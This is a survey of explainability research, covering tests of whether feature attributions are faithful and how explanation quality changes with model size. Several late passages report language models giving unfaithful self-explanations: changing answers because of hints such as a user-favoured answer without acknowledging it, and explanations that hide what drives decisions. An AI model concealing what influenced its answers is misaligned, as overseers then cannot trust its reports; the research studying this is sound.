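Nobody can check an explanation of an ordinary trained network against the truth, because nobody knows which features the network relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgment can't substitute for that knowledge. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays, some of which come from a cancer center that stamps the time in a corner of each image. A doctor would approve of an explanation that highlights a tumor, but the network might have learned to look for the timestamp.

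Experimenters get around this problem in two main ways. Some damage the input or the network and work out how a faithful explanation should respond. Others build the training data so that an accurate network must have used a particular feature.

### Removing the top-ranked features

The cheapest test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the output falls. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its answer for the input $x$, let $r$ be the top-ranked features, and let $x \setminus r$ be the input without them. The formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency are then

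$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

where $f(r)$ is the output with only the top-ranked features left. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For the loan applicant with both advantages, who scores 1.0, an explanation that selects her income has a comprehensiveness of 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 and a sufficiency of 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. One that selects her history gets 0.5 and 0.7, so both measures favor income.

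Removal tests can mislead even on a simple model. Suppose another bank approves anyone with either a good income or a good history. For an applicant with both, removing either feature alone doesn't change the decision, so comprehensiveness is zero whichever one the explanation selects. Zhou and colleagues criticize removal tests for this reason.

These measures can also miss a score with the wrong sign. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the feature with the largest weight and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the weight's sign implied. Most of the nine methods they tested often got the direction wrong. Raw attention weights, which can't be negative, did worst.

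A more serious flaw is that deleting parts of an input creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on, so its output may change simply because the input is strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using ResNet-50, a widely used image network that classified ImageNet photographs with 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average color, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, which shows that the photographs still contained most of the information, although the original network couldn't use it.

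Because of this flaw, a random selection of features can score better than a real explanation. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that detects security flaws in computer code. Deleting the 20% of words that gradients or Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered the network's score by 72%, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%.

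### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), lets the network adapt to the missing pixels. For each explanation method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test photograph, replaced the top-ranked ones with the average color, and trained new networks on the result. If the method had found the pixels that mattered, the new networks should do badly. For comparison, they also removed pixels chosen at random and pixels chosen by an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

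| Ranking used to remove 90% of pixels | ImageNet accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradients | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to gradients | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, applied to gradients | 10.4% |

Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works backward through the network's ReLU units. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over those copies.

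Removing the pixels that the three basic methods ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random, and this also held for 90% removal on datasets of birds and food. Part of the reason is that the ranking puts pixels with large negative scores last, even though they may matter a lot. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, the three methods did slightly better than random. So the result counts against a common way of using the scores at least as much as against the scores themselves.

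Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network may rely on different features. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and every customer with a good income also has a good history. A correct explanation would attribute the model's predictions entirely to income. But if the bank deleted income and retrained, the new model could use history and be just as accurate, and the test would count the correct explanation as a failure. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy, and they recommend removing features in stages to look for a sudden fall.

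VarGrad's success may partly reflect the shape of the regions it removes. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution map is.

### Randomizing the network

A saliency map is an attribution for an image, displayed as a picture of which pixels scored highest. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested these maps by altering the network instead of the input. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until nothing the network had learned was left. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal during this process.

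Randomizing layers changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, but the maps from Guided Backprop, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were random.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the pixel scores. In its map of a bird, the outline was still visible after several rounds of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. With signs included, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline stays visible because Integrated Gradients multiplies an average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, bright pixels tend to get large positive or negative scores even if the slopes are random.

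In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks had learned nothing general about digits, yet Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0. Some maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, so a person judging by eye could easily have accepted them as explanations.

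Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a map that highlights the digit may be correct for the trained network even if a random network produces the same map. They designed tasks in which the two networks' maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. They still agree that a method that ignores the model is useless for explaining it, but they think the test may be too easy to pass to help people choose between methods.

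*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that a method can also pass the randomization test because its maps are noisy. A method scores well if its maps differ before and after randomization, and two maps of random noise differ about as much as any two maps do. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps to explain why they score well.

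Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when a network's upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on the lake, whatever happens in the layers above. The map should assign no importance to the lake before or after the randomization. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to randomization, but that results depend on how researchers choose the random weights.

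### Disagreement between the tests

Binder and colleagues compared the randomization test with a removal test that covers parts of an image with blurred patches, and the two tests ranked methods very differently. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit backward from layer to layer, did poorly on the randomization test but clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the removal test. Relying on either test alone would therefore mean rejecting methods that the other favors.

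*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares measures of faithfulness on tabular data and finds that they disagree, leaving users unsure which explanation to trust. Shanklin and colleagues had proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite orders, and these comparisons show that similar conflicts occur in practice.

The choice of test also affects conclusions about complexity. Liu and colleagues name complex architectures as a main reason for scores with the wrong sign. Using their own tests, He and colleagues found that model complexity seemed to matter less for faithfulness than data complexity.

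### Planting features the model must use

Zhou and colleagues' test depends less on assumptions about how an explanation should respond to damage, because they controlled what the network could learn. They collected photographs of similar bird species and randomly gave each photograph one of two labels, so the birds themselves could not help predict the label. Then they altered every photograph that had one particular label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the image. A network that ignored the alteration would be right only half the time on average, so a network with over 95% accuracy must have relied on it.

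Out of 100 networks, 70 reached that accuracy. Almost all of the attribution for these networks should fall inside the altered region, but none of the five methods (SHAP, gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of the attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would put 40% there.

The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, although its absence was an equally good reason for the other label. An absence is hard to show on a map because there is nothing in the picture to highlight.

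Expecting nearly 100% may be too strict. High accuracy shows that the alteration determined the label, but the network's confidence could still vary a little with the bird, in which case an attribution slightly below 100% would be correct. It is harder to excuse most methods for giving the altered region little or no extra attribution as the networks came to rely on it more during training.

Random labels make this design more convincing than earlier ones. In one earlier test, dogs and birds appeared against different backgrounds, and the experimenters assumed that an accurate network used only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate with either the background or the animal alone.

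They used the same approach to test attention weights. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in one class and to "a" in the other. The network classified over 97% of reviews correctly, so it must have used these articles. But the articles, which made up 7.9% of the text, received only 8.6% of the attention (10.3% on average over 11 training runs). As in the earlier dispute over attention, the network could have carried information from the articles to neighboring words before it applied the attention weights.

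Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, did much better. Nearly all selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label, the models also selected useless articles from the other half.

He and colleagues continued training a network on inputs with a small added pattern that signaled a particular label, and checked whether the explanations shifted toward the pattern as the network gradually learned it. In their example, the correlation between an explanation's coverage of the pattern and the network's growing response to it was 0.979 for the gradient method and 0.607 for LIME. Some methods, including Integrated Gradients, worked well on these tests, although ordinary removal tests had suggested that every method failed on complex data.

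All these designs trade realism for control. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses fully synthetic data, acknowledges that its settings may seem primitive compared with real datasets and the networks trained on them.

### Features that carry no information

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, ran the opposite experiment, in which the models had no pattern to learn. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of periods and commas, and labeled them at random. They trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on these sequences ten times each. The models did no better than chance, as expected. They then recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked highest. Since no position or symbol predicted the label, the top-ranked tokens should be spread evenly.

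On strings of periods and commas, plain gradients assigned much more importance to the start of the sequence. On a scale from 0 (importance spread evenly over positions) to 1 (as far from even as possible), they scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.11 and 0.16, but it assigned more importance to periods than to commas. Across all the artificial datasets, ModernBERT's explanations were usually less biased toward particular positions than BERT's, and more biased toward particular words or symbols.

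These preferences don't prove that the explanations were wrong. A model trained on random labels still computes some function, which could respond more to the first token than to the others. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their overall measure combines the model's bias with the method's. The better evidence against the methods is that their preferences differed on the same model, although methods can also differ because they measure different things.

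Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every method, so they didn't reveal the strong bias in plain gradients. The scores were correct in one sense, because removing tokens barely changed the output of a model that had learned nothing useful. But a user couldn't tell from them that a method tends to pick the first word.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar problem in images. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so it carried no information. In the third, no images had it. Networks from the first condition clearly used the watermark. Their AUROC (the chance that a network rates a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat) was 0.92 on images like those they were trained on, but fell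 to 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs.

The explanations hardly reflected this difference. Under all three conditions, pixels in the watermark area got about twice the average importance when a watermark was visible and about the average when it wasn't. For the five methods tested, which included Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in the area's importance. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2–3%.

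In another experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the color code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The images looked the same, but the watermark now lowered the importance that some methods assigned to the area instead of raising it. One would expect this of methods that multiply slopes by pixel values.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions depend mainly on how much a feature stands out in the image, and little on the model. Two details suggest a weaker conclusion. First, they discarded the signs of the scores, which were the part of Integrated Gradients that responded to the weights in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment. Second, watermarks affected the outputs of networks trained without them, so they deserved some attribution. Those networks' AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on images with watermarks mostly on dogs. Even so,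 someone who saw a bright watermark on one of these maps couldn't tell whether the network had learned a shortcut.

### Suppressor variables

A feature that is unrelated to the label can also improve a model's predictions. Suppose one microphone records a signal, which is either 1 or −1, together with background noise, and a second microphone records only the noise. Subtracting the second recording from the first gives the signal exactly. The second recording, called a suppressor variable, contains no information about the signal, but the model can use it to remove noise from the first.

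If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the recordings are 4 and 3, and the output is 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the recordings scores of 4 and −3, as does interventional SHAP if both recordings average zero. Conditional SHAP also credits the noise, giving scores of about 0.71 and 0.29 if the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. The second recording is useless alone, but it can be used with the first to determine how much of the first is noise.

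In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked through a more general version of this problem, building on examples Haufe and colleagues published in 2014. They count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By that standard, gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the usual removal tests are all wrong to assign importance to the suppressor. Ranking the features doesn't help, since the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that many popular methods also did poorly in experiments on artificial linear data.

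The methods that give the suppressor zero all use statistics of the data as well as the model. One of them scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the microphone example, the covariance is 1 for the first recording and 0 for the second, because the output equals the signal, which is unrelated to the noise.

One reply is that the model does use the suppressor. Raising the second recording by 1 lowers the output by 1, so a score of zero would misdescribe what the model responds to. Wilming and colleagues themselves point out that the best possible classifier generally has to use the suppressor. The dispute is therefore again about whether to explain the model or the data, and the scores are wrong only if people read them as facts about the data.

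But people tend to read them that way, and the mistake can matter. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that a high score for a protected attribute, such as race or sex, may only mean that the model is removing that attribute's influence from other features. Similarly, changing a suppressor could reverse a model's decision without changing the actual outcome the model is meant to predict. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) illustrates the mistake with a model similar to the microphone model. Its weights of 1 and −1 suggest that both inputs contribute equally, although only one contains the signal.

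Suppressors also complicate one of the arguments for retraining. To justify ROAR, Hooker and colleagues created artificial data with 4 informative features and 12 uninformative ones, and tested a ranking that put the 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features, which they took as a sign that the removal test was misleading. But all 16 features shared a strong source of noise, so the original model could have used the 12 to cancel it. If so, the removal test correctly measured how much the original model relied on the 12, while ROAR correctly identified which features held information about the label.

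### Whether the failures extend to all input-output methods

These experiments give good reasons not to use certain methods for certain jobs. Someone looking for shortcuts in an image classifier shouldn't trust Guided Backprop, or Integrated Gradients maps that omit the signs of the scores, unless the method has found a known shortcut in a similar network. Zhou and colleagues recommend running such a test before any real analysis. The results are specific to the method, the task and how the scores are displayed, as the different findings about Guided Backprop show.

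These experiments are much weaker evidence against input-output methods as a class, because methods that use a network's internals failed too. Those methods include Guided Backprop, which changes how gradients pass through individual units, and attention weights, which are part of the network's own computation. SHAP, which needs only inputs and outputs, came closest to the right answer in the bird experiment.

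Zhou and colleagues note that anyone who already suspected the timestamp could test the network directly by giving it the same X-rays with and without the timestamp. Finding a feature that nobody suspects is harder, and it is still an open question how reliably any input-output method can do this on natural data. People can also build models whose explanations hide what drives their decisions, so a method that works on ordinary networks may fail on those.

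In all of these experiments, the known answer is a set of features, such as the pixels of a watermark, so none of them tests whether a method reveals how the network gets from those features to its output. To test that, experimenters need a network whose internal workings they know.

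## Measurements of explanation quality across model sizes

The most direct way to find out whether explanations get worse as models grow is to apply the same explanation method and test to models of different sizes. Only a few research groups have done this, usually measuring size by the number of parameters or layers. Some examine feature attributions, and others examine self-explanations, which are language models' written accounts of why they gave an answer.

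### Feature attributions in deeper and larger networks

Liu and colleagues found the clearest evidence that depth makes attributions worse. They ran their test for attribution scores with the wrong sign on four types of network that rate the sentiment of reviews, varying the number of layers. On both datasets, almost every method gave the wrong sign more often as the number of layers grew.

The task stayed the same while the depth changed, so differences between tasks can't explain the trend. The trend may arise because several of these methods rely on gradients, which describe the effect of tiny changes to the input, while the test removes a whole word. Each extra layer can make the network's output curve more between the original input and the one with the word removed. The experiment did not include LIME or SHAP, which are based on removing features. Depth was also far from the only influence.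 Integrated Gradients got the direction wrong for 4% of inputs to a network that answers questions about photographs, but for 23% of inputs to a convolutional network that processes text.

He and colleagues compared four image networks with between 2.3 million and 23.5 million parameters, all trained to sort the small color photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They ran three tests. First, they tracked explanations while a network learned an added pattern. Second, they showed a trained network more and more of the pattern and checked whether the explanations covered more of it as the network's response grew. Third, they followed ordinary training and checked whether the top-ranked features stabilized as the network's error did. Integrated Gradients, a smoothed version of it, and Occlusion did well on all four networks.

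Explanation quality varied more with the dataset than with the model. Across the three tests, Integrated Gradients had an average correlation of 0.82 on handwritten digits and 0.62 on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 200 classes, LIME and Kernel SHAP did worst of the ten methods.

This gives some support to the claim about complexity, if complexity means the number of inputs. Each digit image had 1,024 pixel values, and each Tiny ImageNet photograph had about 150,000. LIME and Kernel SHAP estimate their scores from a sample of altered copies of the image, and He and colleagues attribute the methods' lower faithfulness on larger images to growing errors in the sampling and the fit. More computation can reduce some of this error. On CIFAR-10, LIME became more faithful as they raised the number of copies to about 500 and the number of image patches to about 70, but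 it improved little after that. Plain gradients, however, were more faithful on Tiny ImageNet than on the simpler images.

In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) tested LIME on four sizes of the language model DeBERTaV3, ranging from 22 million to 304 million parameters. They knew of no earlier work on how model size affects post-hoc explanations of language models. The task in two of their three datasets, MNLI and e-SNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The third, CoS-e, consists of commonsense questions with five possible answers.

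For 100 examples from each dataset, they measured comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence after they removed the top-ranked words. For e-SNLI and CoS-e, they also measured the overlap between LIME's top-ranked words and the words people highlighted as reasons. The overlap is the number of words on both lists divided by the number of distinct words across the two lists, so two lists of two words that share one word score 1/3.

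| Measure | Extra small | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, MNLI | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.823 |
| Comprehensiveness, e-SNLI | 0.726 | 0.724 | 0.764 | 0.778 |
| Comprehensiveness, CoS-e | 0.304 | 0.316 | 0.356 | 0.391 |
| Overlap with people, e-SNLI | 0.282 | 0.259 | 0.254 | 0.256 |
| Overlap with people, CoS-e | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.230 |
| Accuracy, e-SNLI | 92.0% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 93.2% |
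| Accuracy, CoS-e | 33.1% | 33.6% | 35.9% | 37.8% |

Comprehensiveness was highest for the largest model on all three datasets, which is the opposite of what the claim about size predicts. But only the rise on CoS-e is large compared with the sampling error, and it may partly reflect the models' confidence. Comprehensiveness can't exceed the confidence a model starts with. A model with 60% confidence in its answer can therefore score higher than one with 40% confidence, even if LIME picks equally good words for both.

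### Overlap with human marks

Heyen and colleagues found that the larger models were more accurate, but LIME's explanations overlapped no more with the human highlights. They took this as a sign that the explanations don't match the models' internal processes.

That inference works only if a more accurate model has to rely more on the words people highlight. The X-ray network that reads a timestamp could be very accurate, and a correct explanation of it would not overlap with a doctor's marks at all. Low overlap can therefore result from what the model relies on rather than from a flaw in the explanation. Overlap could also stay flat while comprehensiveness rises if LIME described the larger models better and those models relied on different words than people do, although Heyen and colleagues also thought these two results seemed contradictory.

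This experiment could hardly have detected whether better models reason more like people. On e-SNLI, the gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point. On CoS-e, even the largest model got most questions wrong. LIME explained whichever answer the model gave, so most of its explanations there were reasons for a wrong answer, while people had highlighted reasons for the right one.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, made a similar but much larger comparison using images. Their 11 networks had between 6.9 million and 302.8 million parameters. The tasks were detecting COVID-19 or a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and classifying photographs of pets. Each dataset came with outlines of the infected area, the collapsed lung or the animal. Cedro and Chlebus applied five attribution methods, including Integrated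 Gradients, Grad-CAM and a version of SHAP. For an outline containing 1,000 pixels, one of their two measures is the share of the attribution map's 1,000 highest-ranked pixels that fall inside it. The other also accounts for negative attributions, which should fall outside the outline.

The study compared network sizes within three families, making 90 comparisons across the datasets, methods and measures. In 48 of these, explanation quality did not differ significantly between sizes. The largest network did best in 11, and smaller ones matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the differences were small.

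Large networks did better than 11 wins in 90 comparisons suggests, because only 42 of the comparisons showed significant differences. The families contained four, three and two sizes, so the largest network would come first by chance in between a quarter and a half of comparisons. Its 11 wins out of 42, or 26%, are not far from that. The results are therefore evidence against a consistent effect of size in either direction.

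Most of the maps were also little better than chance. The animal filled 30% of the average pet photograph, so a random map would score about 0.30 on the first measure. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on the network. When every network scores so close to chance, any trend with size would be hard to detect.

For collapsed lungs, the scores were near zero although most of the networks classified the X-rays fairly well. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may have used cues outside the outlines, in which case the maps could be correct. They also note that the outlines covered only 1.4% of the image on average, so a slightly misplaced map would miss them.

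In another test, which doesn't use human marks, they randomized the weights in ten layers of a trained network and measured how much its maps changed. For nearly every method, the maps changed more in the largest of the standard convolutional networks than in the smallest, which suggests that the larger network's maps depended more on what it had learned. Between the two transformers, a newer type of network, the maps usually changed more in the smaller one. But Binder and colleagues showed that noisy maps do well on this kind of test, so larger changes don't necessarily mean better explanations.

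### Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

The claim that larger language models reason less faithfully goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023). A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Lanham and colleagues cut this reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and checked whether the answer changed. To compare model sizes, they measured how often a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. If the answer is almost always the same, the reasoning probably didn't determine it. On most of their tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on the reasoning for their answers.

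This doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning was misleading. A child may need to write down the steps of 47 + 38, while an adult can do the sum mentally and then write down the same steps correctly. Lanham and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested models on addition problems. Written reasoning mattered less when the model was larger or the problems were easier. Their measure therefore varies with how hard a task is for the model.

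*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two senses of "faithful" that are often conflated. Causal faithfulness is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, which is what Lanham and colleagues measured. Explanatory faithfulness is whether the text accurately describes how the model reached its decision. An explanation that a model writes after answering can't be causally faithful, since the answer already exists, but it can still be accurate.

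### Whether self-explanations mention what mattered

Siegel and colleagues measured the faithfulness of explanations from 75 models in 13 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and ran the model again. If the new word changed the answer, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

In one example, a text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and the model had to decide whether the man was outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, assigned a 99.8% probability to the answer that the text didn't settle the matter. After "building" was changed to "greyish building", the model assigned a 93.8% probability to the man being outdoors. Its explanation mentioned only the sweeping, not the added word, so the test counted the explanation as unfaithful.

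A model could cheat on a simple version of this test by repeating the whole question in every explanation, which would mention every word that mattered. Siegel and colleagues therefore also counted how often explanations mention words that made no difference. They asked each instruction-following model for explanations of different lengths and combined the results into a score called F-AUROC. For a single length, the score reduces to

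$$\frac{1 + \text{share of influential words mentioned} - \text{share of other words mentioned}}{2}$$

A model that repeats the whole question gets 0.5, the lowest possible score. If 14 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer, and a model's explanations mention half of those 14 and 10% of the others, its score is 0.7.

An older measure, the correlation between a word's influence and whether the explanation mentions it, can rank models differently from F-AUROC. In the same example, the correlation is about 0.15. If the model wrote shorter explanations that mentioned a quarter of the influential words and 2% of the others, the correlation would rise to about 0.18, but F-AUROC would fall to 0.615. When few words matter, unnecessary mentions lower the correlation more than omissions do. It is realistic to assume that few words matter, since only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answers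 on one of the datasets.

The trend with size did not depend on this choice. On every measure Siegel and colleagues tried, models that were more accurate on the tasks also gave more faithful explanations, and within each model family faithfulness rose with size. These results contradict the claim that explanations worsen with size, and they come from the broadest test of it.

However, all three datasets consisted of commonsense questions. Siegel and colleagues point out that plausible and faithful explanations probably don't conflict on such questions when the model is accurate. As models improve, the words that change their answers are more often those a sensible person would mention. A model might then score well by writing a sensible explanation, with no special access to its own reasons. The trend may not hold for a model that conceals what influences its answers, such as a bias that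 its developers trained it not to express.

### Whether self-explanations help people predict a model

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues applied their prediction test to 18 models. They gave the models descriptions of patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas, and asked for a yes-or-no decision and an explanation. Five other language models acted as observers and predicted the answers to similar cases, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

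$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For the largest open model in the Qwen 3 family, the explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. This gain of 10.3 percentage points is 35.6% of the possible 28.8.

In this family, the gain rose at every step from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, but the steps became smaller.

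| Parameters in Qwen 3 (billions) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 11.0% | 15.8% | 24.2% | 29.2% | 33.9% | 35.6% |

In Google's Gemma 3 family, the gain rose from 17.5% at 1 billion parameters to 36.5% at 4 billion, then levelled off at about 34% at 12 billion and 35% at 27 billion. The proprietary models showed no clear trend. For example, the gain was 33.8% for Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 28.4% for the more powerful Claude Opus 4.5. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of capability.

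Part of the rise among small models may come from more consistent answers. If a model's answers to the same question vary, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues calculated that this randomness would limit a perfect observer to a gain of 77.8% for the largest Qwen 3 model and 91.0% for the largest Gemma 3 model, so it doesn't explain most of the shortfall in those two. They did not report the limit for the smallest models, whose answers could be less consistent.

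Explanations from larger models also misled the observers less often. They led all five observers to the wrong prediction in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model and 7.4% for the largest. But the type of question mattered more than model size. The average gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset and 6.0% on moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, the gain on moral dilemmas was −30.4%, so observers would have done better without the explanations.

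For example, in one dilemma a self-driving car could either continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that its principle was not to take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

### Whether models admit to using hints

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as an answer that the user seemed to favor. When a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The models had between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters, a wider range than in any of the experiments above. The rate of acknowledgment was lowest for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash (39.7%) and highest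 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (89.9%). The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its parameter count did.

Young's results on model size also depend heavily on how size is defined. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each word. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B is one of the larger models in the study by total parameters, with 117 billion, but only 5.1 billion are active at a time, fewer than the smallest model uses.

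The choice of text also affects the measured rate. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so people who read only the answers would usually not learn about it. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Differences this large could easily hide a modest effect of model size.

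### Whether a model can report its own computation

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that self-explanations are not explanations, because they don't accurately reflect the mechanical process behind the output. A model writes its explanation the same way it writes any other text, by predicting one word after another, and nothing in this process requires the explanation to match the computation that produced the output. Sarkar thinks such texts can still encourage critical thinking, as long as people don't mistake them for accurate accounts of how the model works.

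The prediction experiments are evidence against part of this argument. Such consistent help to observers would be surprising if self-explanations were unrelated to how a model makes decisions. Because a plausible explanation from any source might help, Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations helped more in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

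The experiment by Mayne and colleagues doesn't quite establish their conclusion that self-explanations contain information an outsider could not get from the model's inputs and outputs. The substitute explanations came from models that had only given the same answer to the same question. An outsider who could ask the model hundreds of questions might learn at least as much as the self-explanation contains. The difference between self-explanations and substitutes was also small, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply.

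Sarkar's central point still stands, because it is about mechanism and these tests measure behavior. If a model's explanation cites a patient's age, it may be correct that age affects the model's answers, and an observer can use that to predict them. But many different internal computations could produce the same answers, just as a formula and a table can produce the same loan scores. The tests of attributions don't identify the mechanism either. None of these experiments measures how much of a network's computation an explanation leaves out, so they can't settle Sarkar's earlier argument that this amount grows with every added parameter.

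### Separating size from capability

The main studies reached different results partly because they measured different things.

| Study | Models | Measure | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Text networks with varying numbers of layers | Whether the top-ranked feature has the right sign | Worse for almost all methods |
| He and colleagues | 4 image networks, 2.3 to 23.5 million parameters | Whether explanations follow known changes in the model or input | Little effect for the best methods |
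| Heyen and colleagues | 4 language models, 22 to 304 million | Comprehensiveness; overlap with human highlights | Comprehensiveness higher; overlap flat |
| Cedro and Chlebus | 11 image networks, 6.9 to 302.8 million | Overlap with human outlines | No consistent effect |
| Lanham and colleagues | Language models of several sizes | Whether the answer depends on written reasoning | Less dependence on most tasks |
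| Siegel and colleagues | 75 language models, 0.5 to 72 billion | Whether explanations mention influential words | Better within each family |
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | 18 language models, 0.6 billion upward | Whether explanations help predict other answers | Better among small models, then level or mixed |
| Young | 12 reasoning models, 7 to 685 billion | Whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint | Size matters less than family and training |

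Lanham et al. and Siegel et al. can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. A more capable model may not need to write out its reasoning, which lowers causal faithfulness, and it may also be better at describing what influenced its answer, which raises explanatory faithfulness.

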